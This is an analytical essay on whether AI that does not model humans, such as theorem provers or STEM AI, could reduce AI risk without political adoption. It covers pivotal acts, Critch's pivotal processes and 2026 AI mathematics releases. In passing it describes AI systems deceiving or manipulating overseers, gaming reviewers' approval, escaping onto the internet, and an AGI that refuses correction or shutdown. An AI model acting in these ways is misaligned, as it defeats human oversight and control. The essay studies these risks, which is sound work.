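# Whether technical breakthroughs change AI strategy without political adoption

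## The proposal and the question it raises

Human-model-free AI is AI that works in a domain such as mathematics or physics without learning to represent or predict people. In most plans for making very capable AI safe, by contrast, the system learns what people want from their choices, approval or corrections, and acts on what it has learned. Some researchers suspect that knowledge of people is a large part of the danger. They hope that a system without it could still do valuable work, such as proving theorems, designing machines or repairing insecure software. Whether that work would make the world safer depends on both the AI and what people, firms and governments do with the results.

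In 2019, Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, set out the case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They thought that the field had neglected the approach and that hardly anyone had tried to turn it into a practical research program, but they did not claim that it would work.

Their main reason is that people can check an AI system's work more reliably if the system has no model of them. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people review the design before anyone lays track. If the system knows a great deal about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably is good, because the system could not aim for their approval. If it also has a model of the reviewers, their approval is weaker evidence, since a bad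 design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student studying old exam papers instead of the subject. Leaving out models of people does not remove the problem altogether. Engineers who keep rejecting designs that look wrong and rebuilding the system will slowly select for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker.

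The other reason is that a system that has gone wrong could hide its activity from its operators or manipulate them, and a good model of their psychology makes both much easier.

### What such a system would be for

In a passage headed "Usefulness", Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system that models people can learn from them what makes a task useful, while a system that doesn't must be given its tasks from outside. Humans, or other systems that know nothing of humans, must turn each useful job into a problem that defines success exactly and makes no reference to people. This is difficult for some jobs. For example, it is hard to say what makes a transit network good without describing what passengers do. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

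But suppose the translation succeeds, and a system solves theorem proving, say, or atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by placing individual atoms. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how anyone would get from there to a good future, or even a somewhat better one, and leave the question open. They do say that giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values would not ensure that those values prevail. They connect this to the researcher Wei Dai's earlier worry that people who behave decently in ordinary circumstances may stop doing so once technology gives them unfamiliar powers.

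The further a task lies from human affairs, the easier it is to keep people out of the system, but the more work it takes to turn the solution into something people care about. Theorem proving involves people about as little as any task can, but a theorem does not by itself make the world much safer. People still have to put the result to use, with whatever institutions and motives they have. The argument about checking helps a little here, because anyone deciding whether to rely on a design has better grounds for trusting it if the system that produced it had no way to tailor it to win their approval.

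### Garrabrant's three claims and Shah's doubts

Garrabrant returned to the subject in February 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who is more hopeful about systems that learn from people. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript. Garrabrant suggested that developers might be able to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of a human mind) that only solves problems in physics and similar fields, that doing so might be safer, and that such a system might be enough to "save the world". In AI safety, that phrase usually means getting humanity past the point where somebody's unsafe AI could destroy it.

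He thought it moderately probable that the safety problem is significantly easier without human models. His reason had changed since 2019 and was now about inspecting systems. With perhaps twenty years of hard work, he said, researchers might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it is reasoning about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling a system that models people for legitimate purposes from one that models them in order to manipulate them. He gave the claim about saving the world only a "small but non-negligible probability". He did not want to spend the conversation on that figure, because he did not expect it ever to fall so low that researchers should ignore the approach. This is a fair reason to put some researchers on the problem, but it does not explain how the approach would save the world.

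Shah was more pessimistic about every part of the conjunction, though by his own account only slightly. He granted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already does superhuman science without human models. But he would bet against getting general scientific reasoning this way, because learning to reason from humans is so much easier. He thought ignorance of people would be a good protection if a system were somewhat smarter than its operators, but a poor one if it were vastly smarter. A system with goals may seek resources, so it may study the outside world, where it would find people. He would also bet against saving the world with science alone, though he thought 99 percent confidence was probably a bit too high. He had already objected in writing that a system without human models cannot consider how society will respond to a plan.

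Shah also estimated that, overall, his preferred plan, in which AI systems learn step by step from human experts assisted by AI, was more than 100 times as likely to work as Garrabrant's. This implies that Garrabrant's plan has less than a 1 percent chance of working. The estimate came from a live conversation and is too rough to rely on heavily.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, asked from the audience for a plausible story in which such a system helps. Garrabrant said that he could not give a good one under today's physics. He could imagine a different physics, in which solving a single hard mathematical problem gave people unlimited computing power, and they used it to run a safer kind of AI that needs far too much computing power now. So he thought that whether science is enough is an empirical question about the world, which no theory of intelligence would settle. Ben Pace,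 who was running the questions, thought that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have found ways to use the lead strategically. Shah doubted it, unless the inventor was already a big power. Joe Collman objected that an inventor who did gain control of the world would still have to make it safe, which he considered the tricky part. Pace also had in mind a gentler version, in which the inventor provides so much value that he ends up more or less in charge of how things go.

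Shah's doubt and Pace's milder version of it both involve other people. A big power has an army and a treasury to put behind a new weapon, and customers or governments have to want and accept something for it to have value. A technical result doesn't provide that backing or acceptance.

In a summary posted beneath Bensinger's transcript, Shah noted that the conversation had mostly not addressed the usefulness question. In a related complaint, a reader wrote there that AI companies have every reason to use whatever method gives the best results soonest and cheapest, and that a regulator would struggle to write rules about such technical differences. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant knew about the incentives and probably agreed on their strength, so they had not discussed them. That was reasonable given what they were trying to settle, but human-model-free AI still needs a developer willing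 to build it and others willing to use what it produces.

### Outputs, effects and adopters

A technical output is a proof, design, program or tool that an AI system or a researcher produces, considered before anyone uses it. Human-model-free AI could produce at least three kinds of technical output.

A proof establishes that a claim is true. The kind most directly relevant to safety is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must do. For example, a proof could show that an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls all the others, never lets one program read another's memory without permission. A design is a plan for something that somebody would still have to build. Garrabrant's own example was reliable brain-scanning technology. A defensive tool is a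 working program that protects whoever runs it, such as one that searches for software flaws an attacker could exploit and writes the repairs.

None of these is yet a strategic effect, meaning a change in who can build or misuse dangerous AI, how soon they can do so, or what others can do about it. Evan Hubinger's 2020 survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, lists a system of this kind as "STEM AI" and gives three ways a safe system could lower the risk from AI in general. It could show other developers how to build safe AI. It could help with research on aligning later systems, or getting them to do what people intend. Or it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist, which the owner could then use to reduce the danger.

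All of these raise the question of how the system would be used. A good example changes nothing unless other developers copy it. Help with alignment research is hard to get from a system whose safety depends on never thinking about people, because alignment is largely about people. An advantage matters only if its owner is able and willing to use it, and an owner who used it alone, without asking those affected, would be carrying out what the field calls a pivotal act.

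Strategic effects can also be bad. A better computer chip design brings dangerous AI closer for everyone who buys the chips, and no one would have to persuade them to buy. There is no reason to expect the outputs that spread most easily to be the helpful ones.

Adoption means that a person, firm or state decides to use a technical output and then puts it into use. A ministry that announces a switch to verified software but never installs any has not adopted it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides from a joint project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies to AI an older division of technical change into invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention. An AI code editor is an innovation, a product made from that invention. Diffusion starts when individuals create simple apps with AI and continues as people adapt to what the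 technology allows. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether the products are useful. Under this division, a new proof or design is an invention, and most of the process leading to adoption is still to come.

Adopters come in four kinds, illustrated here with the flaw-finding tool. An individual operator, such as the person who runs a hospital's network, tries the tool on the machines she manages. A firm makes it policy, as when a bank requires software to pass the tool's check before it can access accounts. A vendor or standards body decides for many others at once. If the maker of a widely used operating system repairs its code with the tool, customers receive the repairs even if they have never heard of the tool. A standards body can get a similar result by adding the check to the rules that an industry's products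 follow. A state can require the check by law, pay for it, or agree with other states that all of them will require it.

Only the state's decision is political adoption, meaning adoption that a government or an international body requires, funds or agrees to. This depends on the use of public power, regardless of who owns the computers. A town hall that patches its own machines is acting as an operator. A bank that runs the tool because the law requires it is taking part in political adoption, even though its own staff do the work.

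The four also differ in whom they have to persuade. An operator or a firm needs no outside agreement and can often act within days. Governments need majorities, budgets and sometimes treaties, and opponents can block any of these. If the company with the most capable AI model uses the flaw-finding tool on its own servers and so keeps thieves from copying the model, it has a strategic effect without any government's involvement, because it changes who can misuse dangerous AI. By contrast, if a chip is designed to report when someone uses it to train a very large model, developers who dislike the idea will keep buying other chips until a state, or more likely several, takes those chips off the market.

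## Why a proof or a design does nothing until someone uses it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that an AI system restricted enough to be safe may have no important use. He makes this argument in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue in which Alice keeps proposing safer systems and Bob keeps asking what anyone would do with them.

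### The provability oracle

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions, called an oracle. Bob compares it with a genie, an AI that acts in the world. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology might stop other AI systems from becoming dangerously powerful, at least for a while. An oracle could do this only by telling its owners how to build the genie, and Bob sees no reason to think that an oracle able to do that would be any easier to make safe. He accepts that an oracle might be somewhat safer than a genie, but the added safety has to outweigh the lost usefulness, and a gain of only 0.01 percent plainly would not.

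Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans. Bob keeps thinking of ways around these barriers, so she limits the AI's answers to a few bits. That is too little to convey the design of a machine but enough to choose between two options, so Alice suggests asking which of two policies would do more to get the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer.

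Her last version needs no trust. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof of it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard starting assumptions of modern mathematics. A separate program checks the proof, outputs a 1 or a 0, and is then destroyed with thermite. The people outside learn whether the AI found a valid proof, but never see the proof itself. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

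"Useless" is a little strong, because knowing that a theorem is true has value for anyone who would act differently as a result. But Alice has trouble naming such a person. She suggests the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Bob asks how confirming it would save the world. So she gives two more general answers.

### Faster mathematics and the choice of theorems

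Alice first answers that the oracle could advance mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob dismisses this as "contributing one more thingy to a big pool", which he thinks people do when they want their favourite work to look decisive.

Contributions to a pool of knowledge can add up, though. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries without computer security in mind, and in the 1970s cryptographers used their results to build public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line. Something similar may be happening faster now. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has already inspired further work in both of those fields. But OpenAI has a stake in this claim, and the further work is still mathematics rather than a practical use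 of it.

Bob can accept all of that and keep most of his objection. He is talking about a particular danger that may arrive soon, and number theory took centuries to produce anything a bank could use. Mathematical results are also available to everyone. Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, so a practical method for multiplying them faster would help a careless developer as much as a careful one. New results would make the world safer only if they favoured defence over attack, or careful developers over careless ones, and general progress in mathematics does neither.

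Alice also hopes the oracle would speed up research on AI safety itself. Bob replies that, in MIRI's experience, most of the work goes into thinking up the theorems. Its researchers have hardly ever known exactly which theorem they wanted proved, and when they did, it was only for about a week. He says that if they had owned Alice's machine from the start, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

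This is one small institute's account of its own work, in a young field whose researchers were still looking for the right concepts. People in other fields know what they want proved. Cryptographers can list the problems that must be hard for their codes to be secure, and an engineer who has written a specification has already stated the theorem. The oracle would save them work, so Bob's claim is too strong as a general one.

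AI systems may also learn to choose theorems. Several mathematicians have suggested that one of OpenAI's models does so already, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some of the questions it answered were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not comment. But a question that is interesting to mathematicians need not help anyone through a dangerous period. To choose theorems for that purpose, a system would need to know what people are likely to do with the answers, and human-model-free AI lacks exactly that knowledge. (Bob has a separate worry, that an AI which suggests theorems has regained much of the influence that Alice took away.)

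### Plans that people have to devise

In a 2019 comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Rohin Shah asked in which futures research on avoiding human models would make a difference. He could see mainly one, in which a single developer gets far ahead of the rest and, with the AI's help, carries out a plan that leaves the developer in control of the world. The AI would have to do its part without considering how society would respond to its actions. That seems to limit the developer to plans that humans devise, with the AI supplying a narrow "superpower" such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly hard to do, though he said he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

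Suppose such a system designs a cheap sensor that can detect a large AI training run from a hundred kilometres away. It can work out the sensor's range, cost and failure rate, but not whether a neighbouring state will tolerate the sensors on its border or whether developers will move their computers somewhere more remote. Its owners have to judge that themselves. The plan could still work, since governments have always had to plan around new technology with only human advice. But the quality of the political half of the plan will depend on the people who write it, however much better the AI becomes at physics. The owners could consult a second AI that does understand people, but then they would be relying on the kind of system they set out to avoid.

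Shah also objected that a developer who keeps knowledge of people out of its AI gets a weaker product. He thought developers could accept this only under strong global coordination, or if one of them had a large enough lead not to fear competition. If he is right, human-model-free AI may depend on political agreement before it has produced anything.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, helps make this complaint more exact by separating two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a proposed way of producing advanced AI can keep up with the alternatives. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. STEM AI, his version of human-model-free AI, could do well on the second measure among customers who want a new alloy, a chip layout or a proof, but it would do badly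 among those who want a salesman, a tutor or advice on whether a treaty will hold. Those customers would go to a developer whose system does model people, so STEM AI would not remove the demand for the riskier kind.

Hubinger's introduction also mentions two routes that his survey leaves out because they do not involve building advanced AI. One is a technology that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage by itself. The other is a worldwide agreement not to build advanced AI, which might follow from a persuasive demonstration that any such system is likely to be unsafe. A STEM AI might contribute to either, by designing the technology or by proving something alarming about a whole class of AI systems. But the proof would have to persuade governments to reach an agreement, and the STEM AI would not help persuade them.

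### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released something close to what Alice had asked for. It had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 of the resulting manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model is surely not human-model-free, since it takes instructions in ordinary language and writes papers in English. The release is therefore little evidence about the safety of Alice's system, but it is a fair test of how much changes when a machine suddenly supplies many proofs.

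Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had one, Infobae reported. Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found problems. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on it. It also revised fourteen others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those without a Lean version.

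So far, mostly other researchers have used the results, and they have used them to do more research. Even that has been slow. The day after the release, Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for many years. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the answers from the best known methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof has a Lean certificate, but almost nobody seemed to have understood it. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without an AI's help, so she used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims scattered across it. Even when researchers do understand the proof, engineers will mainly learn from it that they can stop looking for certain improvements and keep using the methods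 they have.

Other results sound more practical, such as one on matrix multiplication. Under the previous record, doubling the width of two very large matrices increased the work by a factor of about 5.2, and the new result lowers that to about 4.8. But these figures describe matrices that grow without limit, and they ignore overheads that can outweigh the saving at any size people use. When Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *New Math from OpenAI*, a long digest of reactions to the release, nobody had found a case in which the new method was faster in practice. A result on multiplying whole numbers is even further from practical use. It breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but by Aaronson's rough statement of the new formula, it would save less than one part in a billion on two numbers a trillion digits long, before overheads.

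The release includes part of Alice's own example. One manuscript claims a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz says makes it possible to compute square roots modulo a prime, a routine operation in number theory, quickly and without random choices. Computers already do this quickly with random choices. He also passes on a list of possible applications that someone had obtained from an AI, including fusion research and portable body scanners. By early December there was no public sign that anyone had used any of the 722 results in a product or a defence.

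The clearest candidate for a strategic effect was in cryptography. Public-key encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, and a model that solved hundreds of hard problems at once made people wonder whether those problems were still safe to rely on. Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, quoted a security expert at Johns Hopkins University who feared that we "might lose public key cryptography." Here people took the theorems mainly as evidence of what the model could do, and they didn't need to understand the proofs for that.

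The worry turned out to have some basis. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not trace the weaknesses to the October manuscripts, and they and the government agreed that there was no immediate threat to the general public. Still, this is the closest AI mathematics has come to having a strategic effect. If a thief could break the encryption around a dangerous AI model, more people could misuse the model. Defenders benefit from the discovery only if they replace the encryption they use.

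### The steps from output to effect

For a technical output to have its intended effect, someone usually has to understand it, trust it, build something from it, deploy what they built, and keep it running. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. The real chances vary widely, but a brilliant proof mainly improves the chances of the early steps.

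People can miss a result even after it is published. On 24 November, OpenAI published another long paper on matrix multiplication. While reading it, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that an intermediate step appeared to settle a different question, open since the early 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to tell whether a list contains duplicates. OpenAI had not announced this, and Zamir could not tell whether anyone there had noticed, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The result, which is still unconfirmed, might have gone unused if the two had skipped that page.

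People can trust a proof without fully understanding it. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists checked that the theorem in the Lean version, about a million lines of code, was the one that mattered. In November they accepted the proof, while saying "we do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written form, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change the work of physicists, who already trusted the theory.

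The physicists' check is easy to neglect. A computer can confirm that Lean code proves the statement written in it, but people have to confirm that this is the statement they wanted proved. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the solution's Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. A valid proof of something else would be little help to an engineer who meant to rely on the written argument.

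A proof that something can exist may not show how to build it. Among the October results, Aaronson highlighted a solution to a problem that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. It shows that a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it had a suitable source of stored answers. The paper gives no efficient way to construct that source, and nobody can build the device until someone finds one. Engineering designs are closer to being built, but they still need factories, money and skilled workers.

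Deployment depends on people who had no part in the discovery. The US standards body NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so organisations that want to replace their encryption have had approved designs for two years. Anthropic and OpenAI, which control their own systems, now plan to finish the change in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a presidential order this year moved the deadline for the US government as a whole from 2035 to 2030. Operators first have to find out where they use the old algorithms, and some of their equipment cannot accept updates.

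Organisations that have only just installed the new encryption may have to replace it again one day. In the same week as the government's warning, Anthropic published research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It had found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Chris Hickman, chief security officer at the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that organisations can no longer install encryption once and leave it in place. He expects the most trouble at critical infrastructure and other organisations that may lack the money or staff to keep up.

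## Breakthroughs that need nobody's consent

Some technical outputs might change everyone's situation even if customers, standards bodies and governments don't adopt them. One example would be a pivotal act, such as one laboratory using a new machine to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky explained the idea in September 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He said that once AGI becomes possible, there will be, at best, three months to two years in which only a very few actors have it. After that, he said, so many will have it that one of them will destroy the world by making it too intelligent. In his view, somebody has to use the interval to prevent this, and the act has to "flip the gameboard", not just slightly improve the odds.

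His usual example is releasing self-copying microscopic machines that find and melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train most large AI models. He does not propose doing this. He chose it because it is about as powerful, and about as far outside what politicians could discuss, as a real pivotal act would have to be. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it, so nobody else can check how much power it would take or whom it would harm.

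A decisive task is one whose completion would by itself remove most of the danger from later, unsafe AI systems. Most people now use "pivotal act" to mean a decisive task that a single actor carries out, usually without the consent of those affected. Yudkowsky himself defines the term by the size of the effect, so an act could qualify without overruling anyone.

One of his gentler examples comes close to human-model-free AI. An AI that cannot model human minds in any detail builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. One year outside would give them 10,000 years to work on AI safety. Only the fifty volunteers would have to agree to the plan. But it is not quite a decisive task, because the copies might not find a solution, and if they did, other developers would still have to use it. It is also odd to have a system that is meant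 to know nothing about people build a machine that can run human minds.

### The argument that no weak act exists

Many people have hoped for an act that an AI could perform while it is still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that there is no such "pivotal weak act". MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of his reasons for expecting disaster, contains the argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

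1. Other developers will be able to build world-destroying AI soon after the first one can (about five of them within two years), and one of them will do it unless something prevents it.
2. Preventing it means overpowering developers who do not want to stop.
3. People cannot do that with their present means, so they would need an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do themselves.
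4. An AI that capable is not safe merely because it is weak.
5. Therefore, no use of AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop the others.

Supporters of human-model-free AI could accept all of this and still have some hope, because they do not rely on their system being weak to make it safe. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on roughly this point. Yudkowsky replied that abilities are hard to separate, just as nobody can train a system to drive red cars well but not blue ones. He thought an AI could perhaps design microscopic machines without becoming superhuman at manipulating people, but this would not happen by default, and he did not know how to build such an AI. He still ranked it among the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance.

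He was even keener on a theorem prover, if it could be put to use. If an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, he thought it would be the obvious line of research to pursue. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. In that world, a fairly shallow AI might be enough. OpenAI's October release suggests that producing the proof is now easier than finding a way to turn it into safety, which nobody has yet done.

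The argument depends most on the premise that somebody must overpower the other developers. If they were willing to stop, or if their governments made them stop, the job would take far less power, and perhaps no advanced AI at all. Very capable AI would still be dangerous, but nobody would need it for this purpose. MIRI supports the premise by noting that the leaders of some large AI developers openly scorn talk of safety. It adds that even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only gain time, because weaker ones could build the same thing later unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. These are mostly political forecasts that could be right, but the theory of intelligence doesn't establish them.

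The claim that no weak act exists is also hard to establish, since a single good example would refute it and the main evidence for it is that people have looked for one and failed.

### What the intention does to rivals and staff

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky about weak acts but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks that if a single actor can transform the world only by doing something very dangerous, single actors should not try.

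Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) considers a laboratory that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He lists hacking, sabotage by tiny robots, AI-written media campaigns to close competitors, and threats as possible means. He argues that the plan does harm long before the laboratory has any AGI. The laboratory has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with them. As the staff grows, people know each other less well and begin to suspect that some colleagues will turn against the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. Employees who leave tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors, fearing for their property and even their physical safety, take more risks to build AGI first.

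The short post *Claim* models the last of these effects as a simple game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing risks a catastrophe, which is worth -1 to both, while the present situation is worth 0. Whoever builds friendly AI first controls all later AI development, and each developer values winning more than the other side winning. The results were not checked carefully, but the basic case is easy to work out by hand.

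Suppose that if either of two developers races, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. Catastrophe is worth -1, winning 0.5, the other side winning -0.2, and no race 0. A developer who races alone can expect -0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = -0.1, so neither has a reason to start. But fear alone is enough to cause a race, as Critch says. If one developer comes to believe that the other is racing, it can expect -0.4 + 0.6 × (-0.2) = -0.52 by staying out, and about -0.31 by joining if each side is equally likely to win. So it joins, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

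This assumes that a second racer does not add to the danger. Critch thinks it would, but with these numbers, joining would have to raise the chance of catastrophe from 40 to about 58 percent for staying out to be the better choice. A large enough prize for coming first can also put developers in this game without any plan for a pivotal act. A credible plan to shut down the losers makes losing worse, though it is hard to say by how much because Critch gives predictions rather than cases. In 2022 he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy.

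One commenter thought that a laboratory's early intentions would hardly matter, because once the laboratory had an AGI that did what people want, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would talk it out of a bad plan. Even if that is true of some systems, an AI that does not model humans could not give such advice, so its owners would have only their original intentions to guide them.

Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AGI laboratories planning to build and use them. He would rather see a laboratory show neutral outsiders what its systems can do, so that those outsiders could help regulate the technology. Another commenter asked what good it does to say that this is a job for the United Nations if nobody can get the United Nations to care. That commenter called this the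 biggest point of disagreement, and much of the later argument depends on it.

### A process instead of an act

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) offers another way to get a comparable result. In a pivotal process, many people and institutions each make part of the change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure. It would also include a network of devices that emit non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Imposing all this would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone. It would be a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and various states installed them on their own territory. Critch argues that the process is safer because the world changes piece by piece. He also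 thinks it is easier, because nobody causes alarm by trying to change everything alone, and nobody has to staff a laboratory with people willing to try. He admits that the coordination is very difficult and does not predict success. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, whereas a vague plan can easily sound gentler than it is.

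As his questions show, an immune system that covers every country except three leaves those three as the obvious places to build a rogue AI. Willing states can install the system at home by ordinary law, and the police already use force under many such laws, so it is a stretch to call that part a dictatorship. But a country that has refused is not bound by the others' laws. The willing states must either leave it alone, in which case the system perhaps fails, or force it to comply. Critch's distinction still has some value, because coercion by many governments after a public argument gives people more chances to notice a mistake than coercion by one company in secret.

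A commenter who builds hardware and software systems pointed out that the emitters probably depend on explosives, so in practice the immune system would be firing missiles. If it is based in the United States and detects a suspected rogue AI in China, it has to fire into China. The commenter sketched a design in which machines that inspect internet traffic can send only fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor, and a person reviews each alert before the system acts. That would make the system hard to hack. But nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI from its traffic, so the system could miss one even if it were never hacked. The human reviewer also brings back the question of who may order a strike on another country's computers.

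A commenter on Critch's essay defended pivotal acts at greater length, distinguishing a plan that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty. This prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, committees and approvals might make a careful AI project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but so slow that a careless one finishes first. Another reader disagreed, and each gave the other's favoured route only about a 2 to 5 percent chance of being what saves the world. Their disagreement came mainly from different expectations about whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually. If it improves gradually, many small changes have time to add up. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* suggests dropping the term "pivotal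 act" because it pushes people towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer.

### Well-behaved AI that cannot protect the world

If well-behaved AI could protect everyone from whatever careless developers build, perhaps nobody would need to stop those developers. Steven Byrnes, who had asked Garrabrant for a plausible story about science-only AI, doubted that it could. He argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that in many scenarios good AGIs would fail to defend against bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires, and the good AGIs may not have the resources. In some cases, the only adequate defence may be to keep anyone from building the bad AGI.

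An AI protecting a country's electricity grid would need access to the control systems of hundreds of companies, any of which could refuse or take a year to decide. An attacking AI needs no permission, only one company with a flaw it can exploit. The defender is at a disadvantage even if the two systems are equally intelligent, because it respects other people's property and the attacker doesn't. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls part of this disadvantage the "many-to-one" problem, because defenders must secure many points and attackers need only one success. It also says that if defensive AI could decisively shift the balance in key areas, the world might rely less on difficult global measures such as a pause.

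Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He saw only extreme measures left: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a friendly AGI that does the defending and does not let people correct it or shut it down, or building a vast defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He did not expect any of these to happen either, because safe and powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively, and a small error in carrying out such a plan could itself be disastrous.

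Prevention by force requires no consent. An AGI that nobody can correct requires it only once, from whoever switches the system on. After a catastrophe, people might agree to things they would have refused the week before, but by then they would already have suffered the catastrophe.

A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* was much more hopeful, arguing that the owners of an AI well-behaved enough to do research and run industry and security forces could use it to build an enormous industrial base in space, where no state has sovereignty. Any hostile AI that arrived later would have far too few resources to compete, even if its technology were just as good. The defenders could block engineered diseases with physical barriers and sterilization, find software flaws before anyone with fewer resources could, and meet each nuclear missile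 with millions of interceptors. On this view, people need pivotal acts only if they cannot make AI trustworthy enough to expand like this.

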